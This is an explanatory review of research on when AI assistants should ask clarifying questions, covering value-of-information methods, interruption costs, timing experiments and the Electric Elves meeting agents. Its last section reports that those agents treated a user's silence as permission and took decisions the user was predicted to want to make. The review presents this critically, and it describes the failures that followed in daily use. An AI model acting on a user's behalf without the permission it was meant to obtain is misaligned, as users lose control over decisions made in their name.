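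Two games illustrate how stakes affect when an agent stops asking. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold went on to question 17 and gave the same answer. In the medical game, the threshold agent stopped at question nine and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The value-of-information agent kept asking and correctly diagnosed constipation after question 13.

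The averages are less clear-cut. On flights, GPT-4.1 earned the same reward with about 1.5 questions as it did with a fixed four. On the guessing games with questions at 0.01 each, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. But a fixed limit of twenty questions scored 14.40. (These totals correspond to ten animal games and one diagnosis.)

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but their tables show it scoring lower in at least five. The gap was small in three of these and larger in two where the penalty for each question was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games, the method scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10 per question, while a confidence threshold of 0.5 scored 2.28. At a penalty of 0.20, the method scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0.

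In the last result, the model must have overestimated what the answers would add. An agent with correct probabilities asks only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the burden of asking, so on average it can't do worse than an agent that never asks. The researchers also found that the models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated for animals but less so for diseases.

The paper calls the method parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold for each task. Somebody still has to decide that a diagnosis is worth ten times as much as an animal and that each question carries a penalty of 0.05. These numbers are easier to argue about than a confidence threshold, and they can stay the same when the task changes.

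### REVOIR

REVOIR, the method in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, does not use a fixed list of goals or fixed answers. It builds on assistance games, which model helping a person whose goal the helper does not know, and can be applied to answering ambiguous questions.

1. A language model writes five guesses at what the user meant, each as a sentence. It scores how well each guess fits the conversation so far, and REVOIR turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
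2. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each question, it plays a user who meant each of the five guesses in turn and writes that user's answer.
3. After each simulated answer, REVOIR revises the weights, drafts a reply to the original request and estimates how well that reply would serve the simulated user. The average over the guesses, less the cost of reading and answering the question, is the value of asking.
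4. REVOIR also drafts a reply from what it knows now and scores it against all five guesses. This gives the value of acting.
5. It asks the best question if asking has the higher value. Otherwise it replies.

The cost depends on message length. In the main tests, only assistant messages over 100 words and user messages over 50 words incurred a cost.

Replacing the quality of the reply with the logarithm of the weight on the user's true meaning turns REVOIR into REIGN, a method that maximises information gain. Comparing the two shows the effect of considering the final reply rather than uncertainty alone.

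### Corrections as a substitute for questions

An assistant can also learn what the user wants by acting and being corrected. If the goal probability is again 0.6, and a user can dismiss an unwanted appointment and end up with 0.7 instead of 0, acting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, compared with 0.82 for asking. Acting does better here because only users for whom the assistant guessed wrong have to correct it, whereas a question bothers every user. In this example, acting is better as long as the unwanted appointment and its correction together lower the value to the user by less than 0.45.

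REVOIR includes this in its calculation. When a correction is possible, it adds the expected gain from replying again afterwards to the value of acting, and subtracts the user's effort in writing the correction. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its most likely guess, so a best guess with a weight of 0.6 gives a 40% chance.

This reasoning holds only if the user notices the mistake and the assistant can undo it. A correction is of little use after the assistant has permanently deleted a file.

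### How REVOIR performed

The first test used CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. One language model played the user and was given the intended meaning, and another scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The test was run both with the assistant's answer ending the conversation and with the user able to correct it. The small word budget is 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and the large one is four times that.

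| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions and corrections, corrections allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, small budget | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, large budget | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, small budget | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REIGN, large budget | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
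| Ordinary prompting | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |

The scores are close together because the effective range is narrow, from 0.495 when the model answered without asking to 0.619 when it was given the right answer. REVOIR's main advantage over REIGN is that it asked fewer questions while achieving a similar or slightly better score. Its advantage over ordinary prompting was small when no corrections were possible.

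At the large budget, allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's questions from 5.6 to 2.6, and it received 1.3 corrections on average. The other methods in the table asked for more help in total when corrections were possible. At its small budget, REVOIR also asked for slightly more.

REVOIR needs much more computation than ordinary prompting. It used 10,600 to 21,500 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per conversation, compared with about 2,600 for ordinary prompting. Another method took twenty samples from the model and followed the majority on whether to ask. It scored 0.564 without corrections, higher than REVOIR, but used about 74,000 tokens.

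Longer reasoning did not produce the same behaviour. The researchers ran GPT-5.4-mini with ordinary prompting at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. Other models showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that the models use most of the extra reasoning to compose a better answer and little of it to decide whether to ask.

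Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the problem by covering several meanings in one answer. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the film. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers outscored every method that asked questions. In decision-theoretic terms, a clarification was worth little because a single answer was good for almost every meaning. However, the scoring didn't penalise long answers, which a user who wanted one name might have disliked.

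The second test, ADAPT, took place in a simulated household described in text. The assistant had to make breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks before food. Its score was the percentage of these preferences it satisfied.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 28–29% | 0 |
| Model fine-tuned to ask (ReflectionDPO) | 43–44% | about 10 |
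| Always ask | 51–52% | about 22 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 50–52% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 56–59% | about 2 |
| Model told the true preferences | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the fine-tuned model, with about a fifth of the questions and no training. A better description of what the user might want mattered at least as much as the rule for choosing questions. This version of REVOIR estimated the probability of each preference separately. A version that instead considered complete sets of preferences, and had no examples, satisfied only 33–36% of preferences, about the same as ordinary prompting.

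REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask while cooking. This was because REVOIR cannot yet compare asking a question with taking an action that leaves the task unfinished. A household robot would often need to make that comparison, for example when it opens the fridge and finds no oat milk.

Language models simulated the users in both tests. In a small check on CondAmbigQA, human annotators and the simulated user agreed on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 conversations. However, the annotators would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore accept some mistakes that the simulated user corrected, which would make corrections a weaker substitute for questions than the test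 suggests.

The researchers also made the simulated user reply "just go with your best guess" or something similar a fifth of the time, which REVOIR did not account for. It still scored highest when its answer ended the conversation.

### When two questions are valuable only together

Both methods look one step ahead, valuing a question as though the assistant would act immediately after the answer. As a result, they can assign no value to questions that are worth asking as a pair.

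Suppose an assistant knows that the user wants a lunch appointment, but it could be on Tuesday or Thursday and at noon or one o'clock, with all four combinations equally likely. A correct appointment is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and leaving the user to make it 0.6. Each question subtracts 0.1. If the assistant asks only about the day or only about the time, it has to guess the other and is right half the time. Acting is then worth 0.5, which is still less than leaving it to the user, so the answer has no value. If it asks both questions, it can make the correct appointment, a gain of 0.4 minus 0.2 for the two questions. An assistant that considers only the next question misses this gain, because neither question is worth asking alone.

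Here the assistant could ask for the day and time together, but two questions can't be combined when the second depends on the answer to the first.

One-step lookahead can also choose the wrong question. In the animal game, suppose all 100 animals are equally likely. An immediate guess is right 1% of the time. If the agent first asks either whether the animal is in a particular group of 50 or whether it is an alpaca, its guess will be right 2% of the time. The one-step values are equal, but halving the list each time finds the animal in at most seven questions, while naming animals one by one could take 99. The group question gains 1 bit of information, against 0.08 for the alpaca question. Information gain is a good guide here because all the uncertainty affects the final guess.

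With correct probabilities, a one-step agent would not start this game at a cost of 0.05 per question, because the first answer is worth only 0.01. Dong and colleagues' agent did start, and it estimated the value of asking whether the animal was a mammal at 0.26. At that stage, the model's stated confidence in its best guess was 5%. The simulation allowed three replies (yes, no and maybe), so an answer could at most triple the chance of a correct guess, from 5% to 15%, a gain of 0.10. The agent's estimate was therefore inconsistent with its stated confidence, and the inflated value may have kept it playing.

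On ADAPT, by contrast, REVOIR may have asked too few questions. It stopped after about two, even though the penalty for each was only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. A model given the true preferences satisfied 7 to 10 percentage points more of them, so some further questions were probably worth asking.

Looking further ahead would help with both the pairs of questions and the choice between them, but the computation grows quickly. With five candidate questions and five simulated answers to each, REVOIR evaluates 25 exchanges before each decision. Looking two questions ahead in the same way would mean evaluating 625.

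## What an interruption costs and when to ask

Dong and colleagues gave their agent the same penalty for every question, and REVOIR's penalty depended only on the number of words. How much a real question disrupts the user also depends on what they are doing when it arrives. A pop-up window that barely bothers someone clearing an inbox can distract someone presenting to a client. To account for this, a program has to estimate what the user is doing, usually from indirect evidence.

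### A cost for each state of attention

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) inferred the user's state of attention much as LookOut inferred the user's goal. They listed twelve states, including focused writing, browsing documents, casual conversation, a meeting in the office and travel. A Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, gave each state a probability. Its evidence included the user's calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, sounds in the office, the application in use, and mouse and keyboard activity.

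Each combination of an alert and a state has its own cost. The expected interruption cost is the sum of these costs, each weighted by the probability of the state:

Expected interruption cost = Σ p(state | evidence) × cost of the alert in that state

The numbers below are invented and use only three states.

| State | Cost of a pop-up question | Probability while the user types and someone talks nearby | Probability while the user browses in silence |
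|---|---|---|---|
| Focused writing | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Conversation | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Browsing | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Expected cost | | 0.245 | 0.093 |

A program should ask a question whose answer is worth 0.2 while the user is browsing but not while the user is typing. A question is also less disruptive in a window that disappears by itself, as LookOut's offers do, than in one the user has to close.

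Horvitz and colleagues applied the model to alerts about new email. Users check their email now and then without being prompted, so the benefit of an alert is that they see the message sooner. The researchers calculated an alert's net value by multiplying the rate at which a message loses value by the expected time until the user would have looked unprompted, then subtracting the expected interruption cost.

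The same reasoning applies to an assistant that can leave a question in a list for the user to check later. Suppose the delay costs 0.01 a minute and the user will probably look at the list in 20 minutes. Interrupting now saves 0.2, which is less than the 0.245 it costs to interrupt the typing user, so the question should go in the list. If there are two such questions and showing both in one window costs 0.3, interrupting saves 0.4, so it is worthwhile. Horvitz and colleagues allow for such grouping but warn that adding the values of separate messages may overstate the total, because consecutive messages often concern the same thing.

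In their main test, one of the researchers scored the urgency of 200 emails by hand, and the scores correlated at 0.9 with the program's estimates. This supports the estimate of the cost of delay, at least for one person's email. It doesn't support the estimate of the cost of interruption, because the researchers built the network for attention by hand and reported no test of it.

### Eliciting and predicting the cost

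Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid a given disruption in a given state. They report that users were comfortable answering. In their example, a phone call had the highest expected cost, followed by a pager. A small alert with a chime had a higher expected cost than a full-sized alert without one.

They also tried to predict the cost from data. A camera filmed each subject's screen and office from over the shoulder for five one-hour sessions, while software logged computer activity, calendar entries, sound and whether the subject was facing the screen. Subjects later watched the video and marked when the cost of interrupting them had been low, medium or high. They could then give a dollar value to each level for each kind of interruption. The researchers cut the recordings into two-second slices,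 trained a model on 85% of them and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often the model predicted the right level for two subjects.

| Prediction | Subject 1 | Subject 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common level | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Subject's own model, computer activity only | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Subject's own model, all evidence | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| The other subject's model | 0.32 | 0.28 |
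| Model trained on data from three subjects | 0.55 | 0.66 |

A personal model clearly beat guessing, and computer activity alone provided much of the gain. A model trained on the other person did worse than guessing. The combined model did better than one trained on the other person, but its training data included the people it was tested on, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do with a new user.

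The personal models' scores are probably too high as well. Subject 1's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 slices, about once every minute and a half. Because the researchers chose the training slices at random, almost every test slice came from a stretch of time that also supplied training slices. Predicting the level on another day would be harder. The scores also measure only how well the models predicted the level, and the study did not check whether the dollar values matched what people would pay to avoid an interruption.

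The survey *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017) describes mobile-phone research by Rosenthal and colleagues that also favours personal models. Some people don't mind interruptions at work, while others find them seriously disruptive. But a personal model needs personal data, and collecting it can itself be a burden. *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, describes a system that occasionally asked users during a training phase how interruptible they were.

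### What the experiments on timing found

Adamczyk and Bailey (2004), in *If Not Now, When?*, tested whether a program could use the structure of a task to find better moments to interrupt. They asked 25 people to watch recordings of three computer tasks and note where each step began and ended. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be the breaks between steps that many viewers agreed on, and that the worst would be within steps on which viewers agreed little. Bailey and Konstan (2006) explain that a break should help because the person has finished using mental resources for one task and has not yet committed them to the next.

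Sixteen students then corrected documents, summarised short videos and looked up publications on professors' web pages. They did each kind of task four times. An experimenter watched their screens from another computer and interrupted them with a full-screen window in which they had to choose a headline for a paragraph of news. The window came at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment, a random moment or not at all. In the editing task, the predicted best moment was just after a correction and the predicted worst was in the middle of one.

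On scales from 0 to 5, students rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher when the program interrupted at the worst moment rather than the best. They also rated the program 43% more respectful of their task when it interrupted at the best moment. (The paper's introduction describes the 56% as a reduction from worst to best, but a 56% rise corresponds to a reduction of only 36%.) Timing had no significant effect on how long the task took or how quickly students returned to it, although the log recorded only whole seconds.

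With only 16 students, the experiment could have missed smaller effects. Interrupting at the best moment was significantly better than interrupting at random on only one measure, time pressure. In the video task, the window that appeared at the worst moment also covered a clip that kept playing, so many students turned down the sound. A designer could avoid that harm by pausing the video.

Waiting past the first break in a task is sometimes better than interrupting there. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that instant messages were more likely to make people forget what they were searching for when the messages arrived early in a search task rather than late.

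Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, studied whether interruptions slow people down. Their 48 participants, mostly German university students, played a personnel manager who had returned from holiday to a full inbox. They answered 12 emails in each of three rounds. In two rounds, a "supervisor" contacted them about every two minutes, by phone for some and by instant message for others. The supervisor asked about personnel matters in one of these rounds and unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

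| Average | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, from 1 to 20 | 6.92 | 9.46 | 9.13 |
| Frustration, from 1 to 20 | 4.73 | 6.63 | 6.48 |
| Effort, from 1 to 20 | 9.50 | 11.04 | 11.52 |

The minutes exclude the time participants spent dealing with the supervisor. Participants worked faster when the supervisor interrupted them, without making more errors, but felt more stressed and frustrated. Mark and colleagues suggest that people speed up to make up for the time they expect to lose. They add that people may still slow down right after each interruption and recover the time later, which the experiment could not detect. Each round lasted only about 20 minutes, so it is also unclear how people would cope over a whole day.

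Related questions caused about as much stress as unrelated ones. This suggests that a clarifying question can be stressful even when it concerns the user's current task. However, the supervisor's questions did not help with the work, as a good clarifying question would.

*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, a 2010 working paper, conflicts with these results because it reports longer task times and no effect on stress.

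Mark's 2008 paper did not measure how long people take to recover from an interruption, and it does not contain the figure of about 23 minutes that productivity articles often credit to her research. Its participants finished 12 emails in about 20 minutes of working time while answering a question about every two minutes, which would have been impossible if they had needed 23 minutes to recover from each one. Adamczyk and Bailey measured how long people took to bring the main task's window back into view. Their paper reports that the timing of the interruption made no significant difference, but it gives no average.

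Even when measured accurately, the time people take to return to an interrupted task can overstate the time they lose, because they may do other useful work first. An assistant that counted every question as 23 minutes of lost work would rarely ask one.

### Waiting for a better moment

If a question is more disruptive at some moments than at others, an assistant with a question worth asking still has to decide whether to ask now or wait. LookOut timed its offers of help by the length of the message the user was reading. Horvitz recorded how long users spent on a message before they opened the calendar or scheduled something by hand, and treated this as the delay they would prefer before an offer of help. The delay rose slowly with length for short messages, faster for medium ones, and levelled off for long ones.

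Horvitz collected data from several users, but the published graph shows only one user's curve and runs to 10 seconds and 2,500 bytes of text. LookOut came with a default timing model and could learn a personal one from the user's behaviour. The rule estimated when someone had finished reading, but did not consider whether they were busy with something else or what they would lose by waiting.

Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, describe a program that postpones an alert until the user becomes free or a time limit runs out. They assume that interrupting a free user costs nothing.

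Write c for the cost of interrupting a busy user and f(t) for the wait cost after a delay of t, which may fall on other people as well as the user. Let g(t) be the probability that the user is still busy at t. If the program sets its limit at t, the expected cost is

W(t) = [c + f(t)] × g(t) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s) × [−g′(s)] ds

The first term covers the case in which the user is still busy at the limit, so the program has to interrupt after the full delay. The integral covers the cases in which the user becomes free at an earlier time s. It includes only the wait cost up to s, weighted by how likely the user is to become free at that time.

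The derivative shows whether a slightly later limit would be better:

W′(t) = f′(t) × g(t) + c × g′(t)

Write r(t) = −g′(t)/g(t) for the rate at which a user who is still busy becomes free. Extending the limit lowers the expected cost as long as

c × r(t) > f′(t)

The left side is the expected fall in interruption cost from waiting a little longer. The right side is the added wait cost.

In the earlier lunch example, the value of asking was 0.2 lower when the user was busy, so c is 0.2. If the user has a 50% chance of becoming free in the next minute, waiting until then lowers the expected interruption cost by 0.1. The assistant should therefore wait if the delay costs 0.02, but ask now if it costs 0.15.

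When both rates stay constant, this comparison gives the same result every minute, so the assistant should either ask at once or wait until the user is free, and a time limit adds nothing. A limit helps if users who have been busy longer are less likely to be free soon. For example, someone who is still busy after ten minutes may be in a long meeting. If the chance that they will be free in the next minute has dropped to 5%, waiting lowers the expected interruption cost by only 0.01, which is less than the wait cost of 0.02, so the assistant should interrupt.

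A limit can also help when the wait cost rises suddenly. Suppose the colleague will give away the lunch slot at noon and the user is still busy at 11:59. If losing the slot costs 0.5, the assistant should interrupt, because the interruption costs only 0.2. If losing the slot costs 0.1, it should let the slot go. The assistant has to compare the total loss with the cost of interrupting, because the wait cost is rising very fast at 11:59 in both cases and comparing the two rates wouldn't distinguish them.

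Achloptas and Horvitz give a procedure for wait costs that rise along an S-shaped curve, when busy users become free at a constant rate. The program finds the first time at which the wait cost starts rising faster than the interruption cost is expected to fall. It then compares the expected cost of setting the limit there with that of waiting indefinitely, and chooses the lower. (The general part of the paper prints the test for a minimum with its inequality reversed, but the part on this procedure has it right.)

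They also measured 4,803 busy periods among 113 users at Microsoft over three working days. These periods lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds. In the earlier office recordings, one subject stayed in a high-cost state for 21 seconds on average and the other for 202 seconds. If these figures are typical, a short delay would avoid many costly interruptions.

However, the 113 users defined "busy" themselves, using rules based on the active application and whether the system detected conversation. A busy period could therefore end when someone switched windows, even if they were still thinking about the previous task. The paper reports no trial of the policy with users.

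A program also has to predict when a particular user will become free. Horvitz and Apacible's models predicted which of five time ranges would contain the start of the next low-cost period. For subject 1, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 35% for always guessing the most common range. For subject 2, the improvement over that baseline was small, from 65% to 69%.

### When a late answer is worth less

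An alert about an email can wait until the user finishes a paragraph, but an agent with a long task often keeps working while it waits, and may build on a wrong assumption. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that works for 30 actions on a table organized by calendar quarter before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters.

They propose a limit on what an answer can be worth at time t:

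VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(t) is the value of information at time t, and C(t) is the share of actions that depend on the missing fact. If C(t) is 0.4, the answer is worth at most 60% of its initial value.

If the bound holds, the value lost by time t is at least VOI(0) × C(t), and this loss is part of the wait cost. Suppose an answer was worth 0.4 at the start and each minute of work adds 0.1 to C. The minimum loss then grows by 0.04 per minute. That may be acceptable if the user is likely to be free in a minute, but not if they have just gone into a long meeting. The agent can avoid this loss by pausing, or by first doing steps that don't depend on the missing fact.

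Gulati and colleagues assume the bound rather than prove it, on the grounds that an agent cannot undo actions it has already taken, but often it can. If an agent has saved its results in the wrong file format but can convert them in one step, a late answer keeps nearly all its value even though C is high.

The paper's definition of C as the share of actions taken so far that depend on the goal is also a problem. If every action depends on the goal, C would equal 1 after the first action, and the bound would make any later answer worthless. The prediction that C grows gradually makes more sense if C is the number of dependent actions taken so far divided by the total number of actions in the run, as in the example above. The researchers never measured C, so their experiment tests how the value of an answer changes with time but not the bound itself.

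#### How the experiment worked

The researchers took 84 tasks that were each missing the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule or limit), background context, or a combination of these. The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that require software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro involves repairing code.

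The agents received the missing information in the original instructions, after about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the run, or not at all. They could not ask for it, so a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format" arrived at the chosen point. This separates the value of an answer from the agent's ability to notice that it needs one. The percentages are based on the number of actions the same model took when it had full instructions.

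GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did only those from MCP-Atlas. Each model tried each of its tasks three times under each of the seven conditions, for 6,048 runs in total. A task counted as a success if at least one of the three attempts succeeded, so the scores below are higher than the chance of success in a single run. For late information, the numbers in brackets show how many task-model pairs were used to calculate the scores.

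| Benchmark and missing information | Never given | Given at start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal (65) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input (50) | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
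| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 0.63 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

#### What the results support

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a run was almost as good as having it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. These runs were only 6 to 20 actions long, so 10% meant the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Without further information, all three models the paper describes chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When the message asking for CSV came halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

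Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying a missing input stays valuable for longer than supplying a missing goal, until about halfway through the run. The MCP-Atlas figures support this only weakly. An input given 30% or 50% of the way through the run raised the success rate by 0.03 over never giving it, an eighth of the full gain of 0.24. A goal given at 30% still brought a quarter of its full gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, inputs lost value gradually and were still useful at 90%.

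The paper's abstract also claims that information given after the midpoint makes performance worse than never giving it. This does not hold on SWE-Bench Pro, where goals, inputs and constraints supplied at the 90% point all gave better results than no information. An agent can often go back and change code, which may explain why late information helped there. The timing effect may also look weaker than it was, because some of these tasks took a fully informed agent only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same point.

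Timing had no clear effect for goals on TheAgentCompany, where even agents with full instructions rarely succeeded, leaving little room for differences. Constraints made no difference on TheAgentCompany, where every run with a missing constraint failed, or on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.12 with or without the constraint. The results for background context are based on only 5 pairs on MCP-Atlas and 12 on SWE-Bench Pro.

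The other groups are small too. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 on MCP-Atlas means 9 pairs succeeded instead of 14, and the fall from 0.44 to 0.39 is a difference of one pair. Chance probably explains some of the odd results, such as agents doing better when an input is supplied at 10% than at the start. The researchers also suggest that a separate message may be easier to notice than the same fact in a long set of instructions. If so, the experiment makes late information look somewhat more useful than it is.

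More of the agent's earlier work also went unused when information arrived later. On TheAgentCompany, the share of earlier actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from zero when the information arrived 10% of the way through the run to 22% when it arrived at 90%. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38% to 53%. These figures are upper limits on the waste, since an agent that searches a database for the right table may learn something useful along the way.

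The paper argues that the timing effects depend mainly on the task, because different models produced similar rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement between pairs of models was 0.78 to 0.87 on TheAgentCompany and 0.34 to 0.67 across all benchmarks. But the rankings used success rates rather than the gains from earlier information, so models could agree because the same tasks are hard for all of them.

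#### When the agents asked by themselves

In a separate test, Gulati and colleagues let three of the models ask questions. Each model completed 100 sessions on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany, all of which had information missing. The agents' instructions said that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Successful sessions |
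|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | not stated |

GPT-5.2 asked questions in about half the sessions, and the paper calls it an "over-clarifier". But every task in the test lacked information, so that rate isn't obviously too high. Some of the gaps were harmless, and the figures don't show how often the model asked about those.

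Gulati and colleagues also say that the models asked about goals too late, since the best time was within the first 10% of the run. That estimate comes mostly from MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, where these sessions took place, early information about the goal brought no measurable benefit, so the late questions are not evidence that the delay made the models fail.

The researchers hypothesize that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often because it asked better questions. The test was poorly suited to showing this because a simulated user supplied the missing information whenever an agent asked, so even a vague question could get a useful answer. The simulated user also had no other work to interrupt, and neither part of the study penalized agents for interrupting. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may ask more often or at different times.

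## How fixed rules for handing over control failed in the Electric Elves

The simulated user in Gulati and colleagues' test replied whenever an agent asked. The Electric Elves had real users, who might be driving when a question arrived, while their colleagues waited in a meeting room for the answer.

The system ran around the clock at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute from June 2000. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about 15 agents, nine of which each served one person. The researchers called these personal agents Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. The first users were the researchers, whom USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) called "guinea pigs".

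Pynadath, Tambe and colleagues had larger organisations in mind. In an earlier paper also titled *Electric Elves*, they imagined agents that would volunteer people and equipment for an emergency team and arrange their transport. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for the work.

Each Friday agent tracked its user's location from their calendar, computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS device outside it. If the user was too far away to reach a meeting in time, Friday asked whether to cancel it, delay it or let it go ahead without them. The question appeared in a dialog box on the user's workstation, on a Palm handheld or on a mobile phone. Friday then sent the decision to the other Fridays, which notified their users.

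The agents also chose a speaker for the weekly research meeting by auction. Each Friday agent bid by stating whether its user was able and willing to give the talk. Scerri and colleagues describe an auction in which one agent bid that its user was capable but unwilling, and Paul Scerri's agent won the slot for him. For lunch meetings, the agents faxed orders to nearby restaurants so often that the owner of a local Subway wondered about marketing to computers.

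Some of this worked well from the start. Pynadath's group reported that Friday correctly delayed meetings for users stuck in traffic who could not reply. Users found ordinary reminders easy to dismiss, but once Friday told their colleagues they were coming, they felt obliged to arrive on time. However, a wrong guess by Friday could cancel a meeting for everyone, whereas one by LookOut only opened an unwanted window on one person's screen.

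### Two decision trees

Pynadath and colleagues wanted each Friday agent to consult its user before a serious commitment, such as a talk, without bothering the user with trivial confirmations. They had each agent learn this balance from its user instead of setting it by hand.

Their method used decision trees, which sort cases by a series of tests. A tree might check whether the user is in the building, then how many people are coming to the meeting, and end with a prediction such as "delay by 15 minutes". C4.5, an algorithm that Ross Quinlan described in 1993, builds a tree from examples. At each step, it chooses the test that best separates examples with different answers.

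Friday used two decision trees, one to predict which action the user would choose and the other to predict whether the user would want Friday to make such a decision without asking. In *Don't Cancel My Barcelona Trip*, Scerri, Tambe and colleagues (2000) used eleven attributes for the first tree and twelve for the second, including the time and place of the meeting, the number of attendees, and the user's seniority and current location.

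During training, a dialog box described the problem and listed the possible actions. The user picked one and used a check box to indicate whether Friday should ask for confirmation in similar situations. After training, Friday carried out the first tree's choice if the second tree, which had learned when the user permitted this, predicted that no confirmation was needed. Otherwise it handed the decision to the user. Neither tree included a utility for any outcome.

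In *Adaptive Agent Integration Architectures for Heterogeneous Team Members*, Tambe, Pynadath and colleagues tested how well Friday could learn when to act alone. They made five random splits of 58 real meetings, each with 36 for training and 22 for testing. Accuracy usually rose to as much as 91%, or 20 of the 22 test meetings.

This looked promising, but the test treated all errors as equally bad. It also used recorded meetings for which the researchers already had the users' answers, so it couldn't show what would happen when a user failed to answer.

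The results were more mixed in a two-week trial with five people. Scerri and colleagues report on two of them. One user's Friday stopped choosing the wrong action after ten meetings, and that user let it decide everything. The other user tended to choose a different action for each meeting. That user's Friday kept making mistakes, and the user gave it no autonomy.

### From waiting without limit to a five-minute limit

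At first, when the second tree handed a decision to the user, Friday waited for as long as the user took to respond. If the user was out of reach, the other Fridays received no update, and colleagues wasted time waiting in the meeting room for news.

The researchers then added a time limit. If the user did not reply within five minutes, Friday carried out the first tree's choice, treating silence as permission where LookOut had treated it as a "no".

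The five-minute limit overrode what the second tree had learned. Friday asked because the tree predicted that the user wanted to make the decision, then made the decision itself five minutes later. Friday was also likely to be worst at these decisions. Of the two users in the two-week trial, the one who withheld autonomy was the one whose Friday kept choosing wrongly. Two users are weak evidence, but people have an obvious reason to keep control of decisions that an agent gets wrong.

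### Four failures

In their later article on adjustable autonomy, Scerri and colleagues say that the time limit improved performance, but that the system then failed dramatically in daily use. They give four examples but not the total number of decisions the trees made, so the examples show what kinds of error occurred but not how often.

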